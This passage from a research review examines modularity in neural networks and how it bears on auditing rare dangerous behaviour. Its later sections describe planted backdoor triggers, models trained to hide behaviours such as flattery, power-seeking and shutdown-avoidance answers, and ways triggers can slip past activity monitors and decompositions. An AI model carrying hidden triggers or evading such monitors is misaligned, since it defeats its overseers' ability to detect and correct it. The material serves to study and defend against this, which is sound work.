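$$q_k(x)=\frac{e^{E_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{E_j(x)/\tau}},\qquad L_{\text{route}}=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}H(q(x_i))-H(\bar q)$$

Here $\tau$ is a constant, $B$ is the number of images in the batch, $\bar q$ is the groups' shares averaged over those images, and $H(q)=-\sum_k q_k\log q_k$ is the entropy, which is low when one group dominates and high when all are equal. Suppose one of the four groups has a share of 0.97 on every image and the others have 0.01 each. If each group wins a quarter of the images, the loss is 0.17 − 1.39 = −1.22. If the same group always wins, the loss is 0.17 − 0.17 = 0, and it is also 0 if all groups have equal shares on every image. The loss is therefore lower when each image has a clear winner and the winners differ between images, and it doesn't use the images'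 labels.

On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the competing groups lowered accuracy by about one point, from 58.8 to 57.8 percent. Knowing which group won gave 0.65 nats of information about the image's class, out of a possible 1.39. In an ordinary network divided into four blocks, knowing which block was most active gave only 0.04. Images of related classes, such as different dog breeds, tended to go to the same group.

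Much of this difference follows from the training loss, which rewards groups for responding to different images. Removing groups is a better test of whether they function separately. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group that won it most often, then removed one group at a time and compared the drop in accuracy on that group's classes with the drop on all other classes. They ran the same test on an ordinary network and on one trained with an earlier method that penalises connections between groups.

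| Network and layer | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, second layer | 32.2 points | 21.6 points | 10.6 |
| Penalised connections, second layer | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Competing groups, second layer | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary, third layer | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Penalised connections, third layer | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Competing groups, third layer | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |

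The ordinary network's four blocks are arbitrary, yet each one matters more for its assigned classes than for the others, because the test assigns each class to the block that responds most to it. This gap alone therefore doesn't show that a network has separate modules. Competition barely widens the gap in the second layer, although it roughly halves the damage to other classes there, and the gap is clearly larger only in the third layer. The network with penalised connections also has large gaps, but it divides the classes very unevenly, and a single block in the third layer has 86 of the 100. All these figures come from one random seed.

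### Specialists that need each other

Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version with the same extra loss but with all the groups active. The groups again came to respond most strongly to different classes, but the network lost much of its accuracy when only the winning group ran, because each group had come to depend on the others. Networks trained with only the winning group active lost accuracy when all the groups ran. In one with competition in two layers, accuracy fell from 59.4 percent with one group active per layer to 36.2 percent with all of them active.

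This fits Jacobs and colleagues' reasoning from 1991 that parts whose outputs are added together learn to correct each other's errors. A dense network may therefore contain groups of neurons that respond mainly to certain classes but can't perform a task alone. Such a group could pass a test based on activity, and removing it might harm mainly its own classes, but it would fail if it were the only group kept. This is a reason to doubt that anyone could cut a working specialist out of an ordinary dense network, even one whose neurons have clear specialities.

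### A penalty on every weight

Competition requires the researcher to choose the groups in advance. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, tested whether a general pressure towards fewer connections is enough to produce modules. Their main network has three hidden layers of 300 neurons. It takes two seven-bit numbers, $a$ and $b$, and returns five results at once through separate outputs: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. The training loss includes a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, multiplied by a strength $l$ that ranged from 0 to 10 in the main comparison.

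After training, they removed one weight at a time and measured how much each of the five outputs changed. For each task, they selected the weights with the largest effects, up to a quarter of each matrix, and ran the network with only those weights. Without the penalty, the selected weights only partly preserved their task. The selected weights preserved it much better with $l=1$, and far fewer were enough with $l=5$.

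A modularity score measures how far a weight's importance is concentrated on one task. If $p_r$ is the share of a weight's importance that belongs to task $r$, the score for that weight is

$$z=\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{5}p_r^2-\frac15}{1-\frac15}$$

which is 0 if the weight matters equally to all five tasks and 1 if it matters to only one. A weight that splits its importance 60 to 40 between two tasks scores 0.4. Averaged over the selected weights, with more important weights counting more, the score in the last hidden layer's weights had a median of 0.28 without the penalty, 0.48 with $l=1$ and 0.88 with $l=5$. The first layer stayed weakly specialised. The separate outputs can't explain the high scores, because the network without a penalty had them too.

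The kind of penalty matters. Penalising the squares of the weights, which resembles the weight decay commonly used in dense networks, produced larger and less specialised sets of weights. Squaring makes the penalty on small weights tiny, so training shrinks them without removing them. Weight decay is therefore probably the wrong kind of penalty for producing clean modules. The group lasso that Michaud and colleagues used after training to push a skill into fewer neurons does not have this problem.

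Shi and colleagues also joined the parts in new ways, such as feeding the output of the addition weights into the multiplication weights to compute $a(a+b)$. The result was nearly as accurate as the full network, or more accurate at the stronger penalties. This is good evidence that the selected weights carry out a usable operation, but weaker evidence that the tasks are separate, because the tests kept a task's weights instead of removing them, and keeping weights tends to suggest more specialisation than removing them does. The tasks also didn't separate completely. In networks that gave extra weight to one task's errors, the selected weights' relative accuracy (their accuracy divided by the full network's) was at best about 0.16 to 0.19 higher on their own task than on the others. The difference is small partly because the researchers scored accuracy bit by bit, so even a guess gets many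 bits right.

Fewer connections don't guarantee a good division either. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to draw pictures such as a skull or a butterfly. They changed one weight at a time and counted how often the picture still showed the same object, which they took as a sign that the network builds the picture from meaningful parts. Networks pruned by three standard methods scored zero. Networks pruned by removing neurons that duplicated others scored above zero with the same number of weights, so which connections remained mattered more than how many. Do, Shah and colleagues conclude that strong structure of this kind "is not the default outcome" of gradient training.

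### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) constrained language models much more strongly. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They began with a dense model and gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights allowed. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also allowed only about one in four activations to be nonzero.

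"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" tested sparse models on 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, it searched for the smallest circuit that reached a set level of performance when everything outside the circuit was held at its average activation. The circuits in the sparse models had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models that predicted text equally well.

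The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Removing a task's circuit from the full model severely harmed performance on that task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. It is uncertain whether other tasks would survive the removal, which a double dissociation would also require. The main parts of the string circuit have 41 connections in total, so most of those connections serve something else. The parts of a circuit that counts nested brackets have 283 connections. Gao and colleagues also report that concepts remain spread over several neurons or channels that have other uses, especially in complex tasks.

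The same weights are zero for every input, as in a winning lottery ticket. This sparsity makes the circuits easier to find, but it doesn't by itself make the model use different parts on different inputs.

Dense models may carry out similar computations in a more tangled form. The bracket circuit averages over all the preceding tokens, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute its signal and make the model choose the wrong closing bracket. It did, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many single weights have a clear explanation in weight-sparse models, which is not true of dense ones. This suggests how much more tangled dense models are.

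Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the maps to carry the change over to the dense model, which became much more likely to use the other mark. But the sparse model was trained to match the dense one, so like Boix-Adsera's experts, it may imitate the dense model without dividing the dense model's weights.

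Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. At a given total size, making the weights sparser simplifies the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting text. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has simpler circuits and predicts text better, but Gao and colleagues could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits simple.

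### One pool of experts per document

Training a model that already has experts to form separate modules takes much less compute. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) is based on the idea that the tokens of one document usually concern the same subject. For each document, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens and forms a pool of the experts with the highest averages. It then selects each token's experts only from that pool.

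Suppose there are four experts, the pool holds two, and each token uses one. The router gives a document's three tokens the probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4). The averages are 0.40, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.20, so the pool consists of experts 1 and 2. The third token would use expert 4 if there were no pool, but uses expert 2 instead.

Wang, Bhagia and Min trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Each token uses about 1 billion of the parameters and eight of the 128 experts in each layer. The researchers randomly varied the size of each document's pool of experts, because models trained with a fixed pool size did worse with other sizes. They also had to balance the experts' workload over many documents at once, because balancing over only a few conflicted with the pools and made training unstable.

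They then kept only the experts that the router used most for one subject area and deleted the rest. The table shows average accuracy on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25 percent. The model in the third column trained as an ordinary MoE for a trillion tokens and used document pools only for a final 50 billion.

| Experts kept per layer | Ordinary MoE | Pools only at the end | Pools throughout (EMO) |
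|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.4% | 42.3% | 42.8% |
| 32 | 30.8% | 38.8% | 41.4% |
| 16 | 24.6% | 35.4% | 39.9% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 32.1% | 36.1% |

With 16 experts, or 12.5 percent of the total, EMO loses about three points and the ordinary MoE drops to the level of guessing. On GSM8K maths problems, EMO solves 12.2 percent with 16 experts, about as many as with all of them, while the ordinary model falls from 13.9 to 2.3 percent. The full EMO model scores 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than the ordinary one on most other tests.

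The ordinary model's experts may still have specialities despite its collapse. When the researchers grouped tokens by the experts they use, the ordinary model's groups corresponded to prepositions, articles, proper names and the like, while EMO's corresponded to subjects such as health or US politics. A medical text contains prepositions and names, so the ordinary model needs experts from most of its groups to process it. A dense network could likewise consist of specialists and still fail every test that looks for a part devoted to one subject.

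The model that used pools only at the end of training is the most informative case for the mixture claim. About 5 percent more training closed roughly 70 percent of the gap between the ordinary MoE and EMO with 16 experts. The small amount of extra training suggests that the ordinary model was not far from a division by subject. But the 50 billion tokens in this final stage are also enough to teach experts new things, so the stage may have created much of the division.

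The tests show that a small set of experts is enough for a subject, but they don't show whether the model could still handle other subjects without that set. EMO's small sets also work poorly on MMLU's miscellaneous questions. In versions of the models trained on 130 billion tokens, EMO's score on these questions fell from 52.2 to 39.8 percent when it was limited to 32 experts, while a model built with only 32 experts scored 50.1 percent. EMO's drop is what one would expect if its experts had divided up the subjects.

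### Sending knowledge to chosen weights

Competition and document pools let training decide what each part will do. Cloud and colleagues proposed a more direct approach in 2024, called gradient routing, in which the developer decides which weights may learn from which data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved it with a method called selective gradient masking. In each transformer block, they reserve a small set of weights, $\theta_f$, for knowledge they want to be able to remove, and leave the rest, $\theta_r$, for everything else. They treat the training data in three ways:

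- On examples labelled as unwanted, the whole network runs, but only $\theta_f$ changes.
- On examples labelled as safe, $\theta_f$ is zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
- On unlabelled examples, training proceeds as usual.

After training, they permanently set $\theta_f$ to zero. They first tested this on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. The reserved part of each block was one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 2,048 MLP neurons.

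In practice, a developer will never find every unwanted example, so Shilov and colleagues left some of the Spanish unlabelled. With a fifth of it (144 million tokens) unlabelled, the model without its reserved part was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By that measure, less than 1 percent of the information in the unlabelled text had leaked into the other weights. Leakage was lower in larger models, at least between 8 and 64 million parameters.

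This seems to happen because the division reinforces itself. Even without masking, training on Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights, presumably because they already processed Spanish and were the easiest place to improve it. This suggests that specialists can be stable once they exist, and that ordinary training may lack only something to start the division. However, developers supplied labelled examples throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how long the division would last without them.

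A larger test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. Removing the reserved part harmed predictions about biology more than leaving biology articles out of the training data did, because articles on other subjects also contain some biology. The method also outperformed a strict filter that removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well. The model's general knowledge suffered as much as if it had been trained with 5 to 6 percent less computation.

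If the removed knowledge is easy to recover, the lesion only hid it. To test this, Shilov and colleagues retrained the models on a mixture of biology and other text until the models predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model does.

| How biology was removed | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, a method applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Training without biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
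| Training without biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The masked model relearned biology about as slowly as models that were never trained on the biology articles. Part of its resistance to relearning may come from being slightly worse overall. In the later stages of retraining, it was no more resistant than a filtered model that was equally good at general text.

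*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the approach to behaviour, using a removable add-on to absorb unintended behaviour during training. The models had 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for fine-tuning on examples.

### Which conditions the added pressure secures

The table compares the methods on the four conditions of the mixture claim.

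| Method | Sparse use | Stable grouping | Separable function | Rare use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing groups | Yes, by design | Yes, by design | Partly, clearest in the third layer | No, each group wins about a quarter of images |
| Penalty on weights | No, every input involves all five tasks | Partly | Partly, tested by keeping weights | No |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Partly | Uncertain, circuits may overlap | Partly, effects on other tasks uncertain | Not tested |
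| EMO | Yes, by design | Yes, within subjects | Partly, tested by keeping experts | No, training balances the experts |
| Selective gradient masking | Only for the reserved part | Yes, by design | Yes, in one direction | Possible, tested at 3.7% of tokens |

Most of the coarse divisions reduced performance only slightly. Splitting images into four groups, or experts by subject, lowered accuracy by at most a few points, and separating biology from other knowledge lost the equivalent of 5 to 6 percent of the training computation. Separating Spanish from English had a larger effect, leaving the masked model only about as good at English as a model trained on filtered text was after 80 percent of its training. Isolating single behaviours, such as closing a string, took at least a hundred times as much computation, although Gao and colleagues expect better training methods and software to reduce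 this. Ordinary networks may therefore be fairly close to dividing into broad areas but far from dividing into narrow specialists.

None of the methods produced rarely used parts on its own. Without the balance term, one competing group can win every image, much like the favoured experts in Shazeer and colleagues' models. Competition therefore tends to produce one generalist instead of many rarely used specialists. Selective gradient masking can reserve weights for something rare, but only if the developer already has labelled examples of it.

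## What each answer means for auditing rare dangerous behaviour

An auditor can look for dangerous behaviour by running a model on many inputs and checking the outputs. This requires no knowledge of how the model works inside, but it is slow and expensive when the behaviour is rare. Examining the network itself might be quicker, but how much quicker depends on whether the behaviour has its own neurons, has a component that can be found only by decomposing the network, or relies on the same parts of the network as everything else the model does.

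### How many queries it takes

Suppose each query produces the behaviour with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ queries all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, this must be at most 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

The last step holds because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. If $p$ is one in a million, the auditor needs about 3 million queries. With only one million, the auditor would miss the behaviour 37 percent of the time.

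Estimating the probability of a rare behaviour takes more queries than seeing it once. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) suggests about a million samples for an event with a probability of one in 100,000. The event would then occur ten times on average, and an estimate based on ten occurrences is typically off by about a third. A service that answers a billion queries a day would produce a one-in-a-million behaviour about 1,000 times a day.

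The calculation assumes that the test queries come from the same mix as the queries in actual use. If a behaviour appears only in a kind of conversation that the test leaves out, more queries from the test mix won't reveal it.

A behaviour can also be rare for either of two reasons. Few inputs may trigger it, or the model may seldom produce the words that start it, since models usually choose each token partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) showed how common the second case is by testing five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely token, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with randomly sampled tokens, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

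If a behaviour is rare because it starts with a rarely sampled token, the network does the same computation every time until that token is sampled. Whether the behaviour starts doesn't depend on a rarely used part of the network, so the mixture claim matters mainly for behaviours that depend on rare inputs.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict failures that don't appear in a small test. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. Even if every answer in a test is safe, some queries have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the highest ones hint at what a larger set of queries would contain.

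Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, suggests that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive constants. Jones and colleagues estimate them from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and then extrapolate. Suppose one query in 100 reaches a probability of $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 reaches $10^{-6}$. Ten times as many queries multiplied the exponent by three-quarters, so the forecast is $10^{-4.5}$ for one query in 10,000 and about $10^{-3.4}$ for one in 100,000.

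They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 requests. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single run of the model instead of repeated sampling. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the test requests was too low 72 percent of the time.

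The method also worked for behaviours that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts (instructions that set up a model for a job) and forecast how many would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose answers such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown to multiple-choice questions. The typical forecast was off by a factor of about 11, while the simpler method's was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

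These forecasts assume that the riskiest test queries are milder versions of the riskiest queries in deployment. A rarely used specialist would break that assumption. Suppose one query in a million contains a trigger that always produces the behaviour, and no other query activates the part of the network responsible. A test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly not include the trigger, so the forecast will be the same whether or not the trigger exists. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

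### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a narrower problem in which they could check the answer. They fed random text of a specified kind, such as Python tokens ending in a colon, to transformers with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top prediction. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured using 4.3 billion runs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these events even once.

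The more accurate approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution $q$ that makes the behaviour more common and then corrects for the alteration:

$$\Pr(\text{behaviour})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,B(x)\right]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the original probability of input $x$, and $B(x)$ is 1 if the model shows the behaviour on $x$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the alteration makes every input that causes the behaviour 100,000 times as likely. Each sample that shows the behaviour then counts as 1/100,000, so if 100 of 1,000 samples show it, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million.

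The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find any input that causes the behaviour. Its best version splits the network's final activations on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. This method beat plain sampling but did worse than importance sampling.

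Importance sampling fails if the search can't find inputs that cause the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. So an audit may be able to estimate how likely a behaviour is without finding an input that causes it.

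Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran this benchmark and found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest events. Recombining activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Their own method works in stages. For example, it might reach a one-in-a-million event through six steps, with one in ten samples passing each step. The samples are activity vectors rather than texts, and the method keeps and varies the ones that come closest to producing the target token. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered. For a safety audit, an overestimate is usually better than a zero, which can be mistaken for proof of safety.

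Both activity-based methods start from the network's activity on ordinary inputs. If a trigger pushes the activity in a direction in which those inputs hardly move it, the methods have little to extrapolate from. This is an inference, since neither study tested planted triggers.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to complete answers from larger models. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its activity, sampled answers from that version, and reweighted them to match the original model's probabilities. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Seeing such an answer even once would take about 30,000 ordinary samples.

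Two of their findings limit what such an estimate means. The first is that rewording a request could greatly change the probability. For one request to Phi-4, it was $5\times10^{-12}$ in the original wording and 0.0015 in the riskiest of 25 rewordings, about 300 million times higher. The rewordings asked for essentially the same thing and weren't designed to get around the model's safeguards. The second concerns the unsafe version of the model, which the method builds from examples of known harmful behaviour. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that estimates become unreliable when this version seldom produces some of the failures that the original is capable of. Those failures are likely to include behaviours that nobody has thought of.

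### If the behaviour has its own neurons

If dense networks keep rare functions in separate groups of neurons, an auditor could run a large and varied sample of text through the model, record how often each neuron fires, and list the ones that seldom or never do. The auditor would then find out what activates each group and what the model loses without it.

A model with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each has about 459,000 neurons. If 1 percent of them seldom fired, the auditor would have a long but manageable list of about 4,600 to examine, or fewer items if the neurons fell into groups.

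An auditor might not need to understand rarely used neurons to remove a dangerous behaviour that depends on them. Partway through training, Wild and Anderson removed every neuron that was inactive on one batch, and the model's accuracy did not fall. An auditor could switch off every neuron in a finished model that stays inactive on a large, trusted sample. If a dangerous behaviour had its own neurons and the sample never activated them, this would remove the behaviour even if the auditor had never observed it. It would also remove harmless rare abilities, such as reading an uncommon script, so the developer would have to decide which ones to restore.

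Monitoring during use would be harder, because an alarm for any rarely used neuron would go off too often. If each of the 4,600 neurons fired on one token in 100,000, one of them would fire about every 22 tokens on average. The auditor would first have to work out which neurons matter, or wait for several neurons from the same group to fire together.

Much of the evidence makes this convenient situation unlikely. Gated neurons have no clear "off" state, and the frequency argument predicts that rare functions will share neurons when neurons are scarce. Developers could create the situation with selective gradient masking, but only for behaviours they have anticipated.

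### If the part appears only after a decomposition

A behaviour may instead have its own directions in the network's activity, or its own parameter components, while every neuron involved also has other functions. An auditor who counted how often neurons fire would then find nothing unusual. They would have to decompose the network and then run the same audit on the resulting parts.

The closest thing to a demonstration uses Gaperon, a family of English and French language models. During training, its developers planted a harmless trigger, a phrase of three Latin words that makes the model continue an English text in French. A second phrase makes it switch to German. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two of these models. They looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary text or translation requests, then removed those features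 to see whether the model stopped switching languages.

In one middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, many features detected the trigger almost perfectly. But removing those in the attention and MLP outputs had almost no effect. The features that mattered were in the residual stream, the running total to which every part of the network adds its output. In the strongest French run, removing the selected features there lowered the share of triggered texts that continued in French from 82 to 3 percent. In a German run, the share fell from 92 percent to zero.

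An auditor can therefore find a reliable sign of a planted behaviour, switch it off, and still not remove the behaviour. The result shows that a trigger can have its own separable directions. But it doesn't fully meet the condition of separable function, which also requires the model to keep its ordinary French after the removal. The researchers also knew the trigger from the start, which a real auditor would not.

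*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the same model. Around ten attention heads in the early layers combine the Latin words into one signal, and none contributes more than about 3 percent of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the last MLP layer turns it into a preference for French words. A simple classifier, trained to tell French from English using the model's activity, labelled the triggered text as English through most of the later layers. A monitor for a known behaviour may therefore miss the state that leads to it.

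### If a small trigger sets off shared machinery

The last possibility is that a dangerous behaviour consists almost entirely of ordinary abilities. A model that sabotages a program uses the same knowledge of programming as one that repairs it. The only rare part might be the mechanism that detects when to sabotage, and that could be very small.

Gaperon partly fits this description too. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ranked the model's attention heads twice, by importance for responding to the trigger and by importance for ordinary French or German. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the two top-ten lists shared five heads for French and six for German. The overlap was well above chance in all three model sizes. So the trigger seems to have its own directions in the middle of the network, but much of the rest of its mechanism is also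 used for ordinary language.

This makes triggers hard to remove without harming the model. Kulumba and colleagues found that the trigger's whole effect passes through the activity at a single token. Corrupting that activity in any layer stopped the language switch but also hindered the model's capabilities. Removing selected directions, as Antoun and colleagues did, is more precise, but it requires knowing which directions to remove. Lasnier and colleagues also note that methods that look for abnormal activity can miss triggers that work through the model's normal mechanisms. They leave open whether harmful triggers work the same way.

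Some evidence on harmful requests supports this. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful prompt made the model's internal activity resemble its activity on harmless prompts.

Even a model with built-in experts doesn't seem to handle harmful requests with a separate set of them. In *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) recorded which experts Mixtral used on ten harmless and ten harmful prompts. Siddiky classed 216 of the model's 256 experts as shared, 22 as favouring harmless prompts and 18 as favouring harmful ones. An expert counted as shared if its share of the layer's work differed by less than 0.05 between the two groups, which is a fairly large margin because the average share is only 0.125 with eight experts per layer. But with only ten prompts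 per group, some of the 40 apparent preferences could be chance. Randomly relabelling the prompts would have shown how many to expect.

Siddiky then switched off the five experts that most favoured harmless prompts and gave the model 100 harmful requests. Refusals fell from 24 to 14. Eighteen requests went from refused to answered and eight went the other way. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 8 percent of the time. Switching off five experts chosen by a gradient-based measure gave a clearer result. Refusals fell from 34 to 22, with 15 requests going from refused to answered and three going the other way. But the unaltered model refused 24 requests in one run and 34 in the other, a gap as large as the first effect. The study also didn't compare these results with switching off five random experts. It suggests that refusal is spread over much of the model, but it's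 weak evidence about any particular expert.

The table shows what four auditing methods would yield in each situation.

| Method | Own neurons | Own directions or components | Shared machinery and a small trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting how often parts are active | A list of seldom-used neurons to examine | Nothing from neurons, but a similar list after a decomposition | At most the part that recognises the trigger |
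| Monitoring activity during use | A possible alarm when a known group fires | A possible alarm if the decomposition found the right direction | Mostly normal activity, with few signs to watch for |
| Ablation | Removes the behaviour and spares the rest | Does the same, but only in the right coordinates | Harms ordinary abilities unless it targets the trigger alone |
| Sampling outputs | About 3/*p* queries | About 3/*p* queries | About 3/*p* queries |

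Sampling takes the same effort in every case because it doesn't use the network's structure. It is therefore the most dependable method when nobody knows which case applies, but it doesn't become more efficient if the network has specialists.

Rarity makes the behaviour hard to monitor in all three situations. If one query in a million is dangerous, a monitor that catches every case but also flags 1 percent of harmless queries will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each dangerous query. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers of a model's activity could detect when deliberately backdoored test models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99 percent. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Even an AUROC this high doesn't guarantee a low enough false-alarm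 rate for behaviour this rare.

### Parts that stay silent through the whole test

Most of these methods depend on the behaviour, or at least the part behind it, becoming active while someone is recording. Suppose a part fires on one token in ten million. The chance that it stays silent through a test of a million tokens is

$$(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx e^{-0.1}\approx 0.90$$

So the test misses it about 90 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once would take about 30 million tokens. In practice the odds are worse, because tokens in the same text are related. If the part fires only when its subject comes up, and fires ten times each time, the subject comes up only once in 100 million tokens and the test misses it 99 percent of the time.

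Decompositions learned from data should have the same blind spot, though this is an inference from how they are trained. An SAE or a parameter decomposition minimises an average error over its training inputs. If two decompositions behave identically on all those inputs and differ only on an unseen trigger, they have the same error, so training does not favour the one that represents the trigger correctly.

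Antoun and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They trained SAEs on text with different amounts of triggered material. The table shows the best feature's F1 score for detecting the French trigger in two layers of the larger model.

| Triggered examples in the SAE's training data | Layer 15 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| About 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| About 1% | 1.00 | 0.87 |

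In layer 15, an SAE trained without the trigger still had a feature that detected it well, perhaps because the trigger reuses mechanisms that ordinary text also activates. But Antoun and colleagues needed triggered prompts to identify that feature. Some of the SAEs trained without the trigger also lost its signal. When the model ran on one such SAE's reconstruction of its activity, the French trigger worked only 16 percent of the time, and with another's, the German trigger never worked. An auditor who examined only these reconstructions would have seen a nearly harmless model. In layer 26, however, the reconstructions mostly preserved the trigger's effect.

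A possible advantage of parameter decomposition is that, in the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, the components and the leftover add up to the original weights. The sum therefore includes the weights behind any unseen behaviour, even if they never counted as important. An auditor could in principle run the full model alongside a version with only the components that seem necessary, and treat a large disagreement as a warning. At present the two versions disagree too often for this to work, because the reduced one performs like a model that has had about a tenth of the training.

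### Searching without knowing the trigger

Some auditors have tried to find planted behaviours without being told what they were. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a country, and not to admit to it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

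With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without looking inside the model. It used a second model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that examined or altered the model's internal activity helped less. On one of the easier groups of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but on harder groups they had little effect or lowered it. SAEs gave little benefit on any group.

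The coverage limit may explain part of this. The SAE tool analysed activity on 50 generic prompts, and a behaviour that needs a special context may not have been active on any of them. But it can't explain all of it, because several of the planted behaviours appear in ordinary conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often neglected useful tools, mistook noise for evidence, or failed to draw the right conclusion from what it found.

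Another approach gets the rare input from the model itself. Models memorise some of their training text, so a model that learned a trigger from planted examples may reproduce parts of those examples when it generates text freely. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a Microsoft scanner based on this idea, which flagged 36 of 41 models with planted triggers and none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5 percent of the time.

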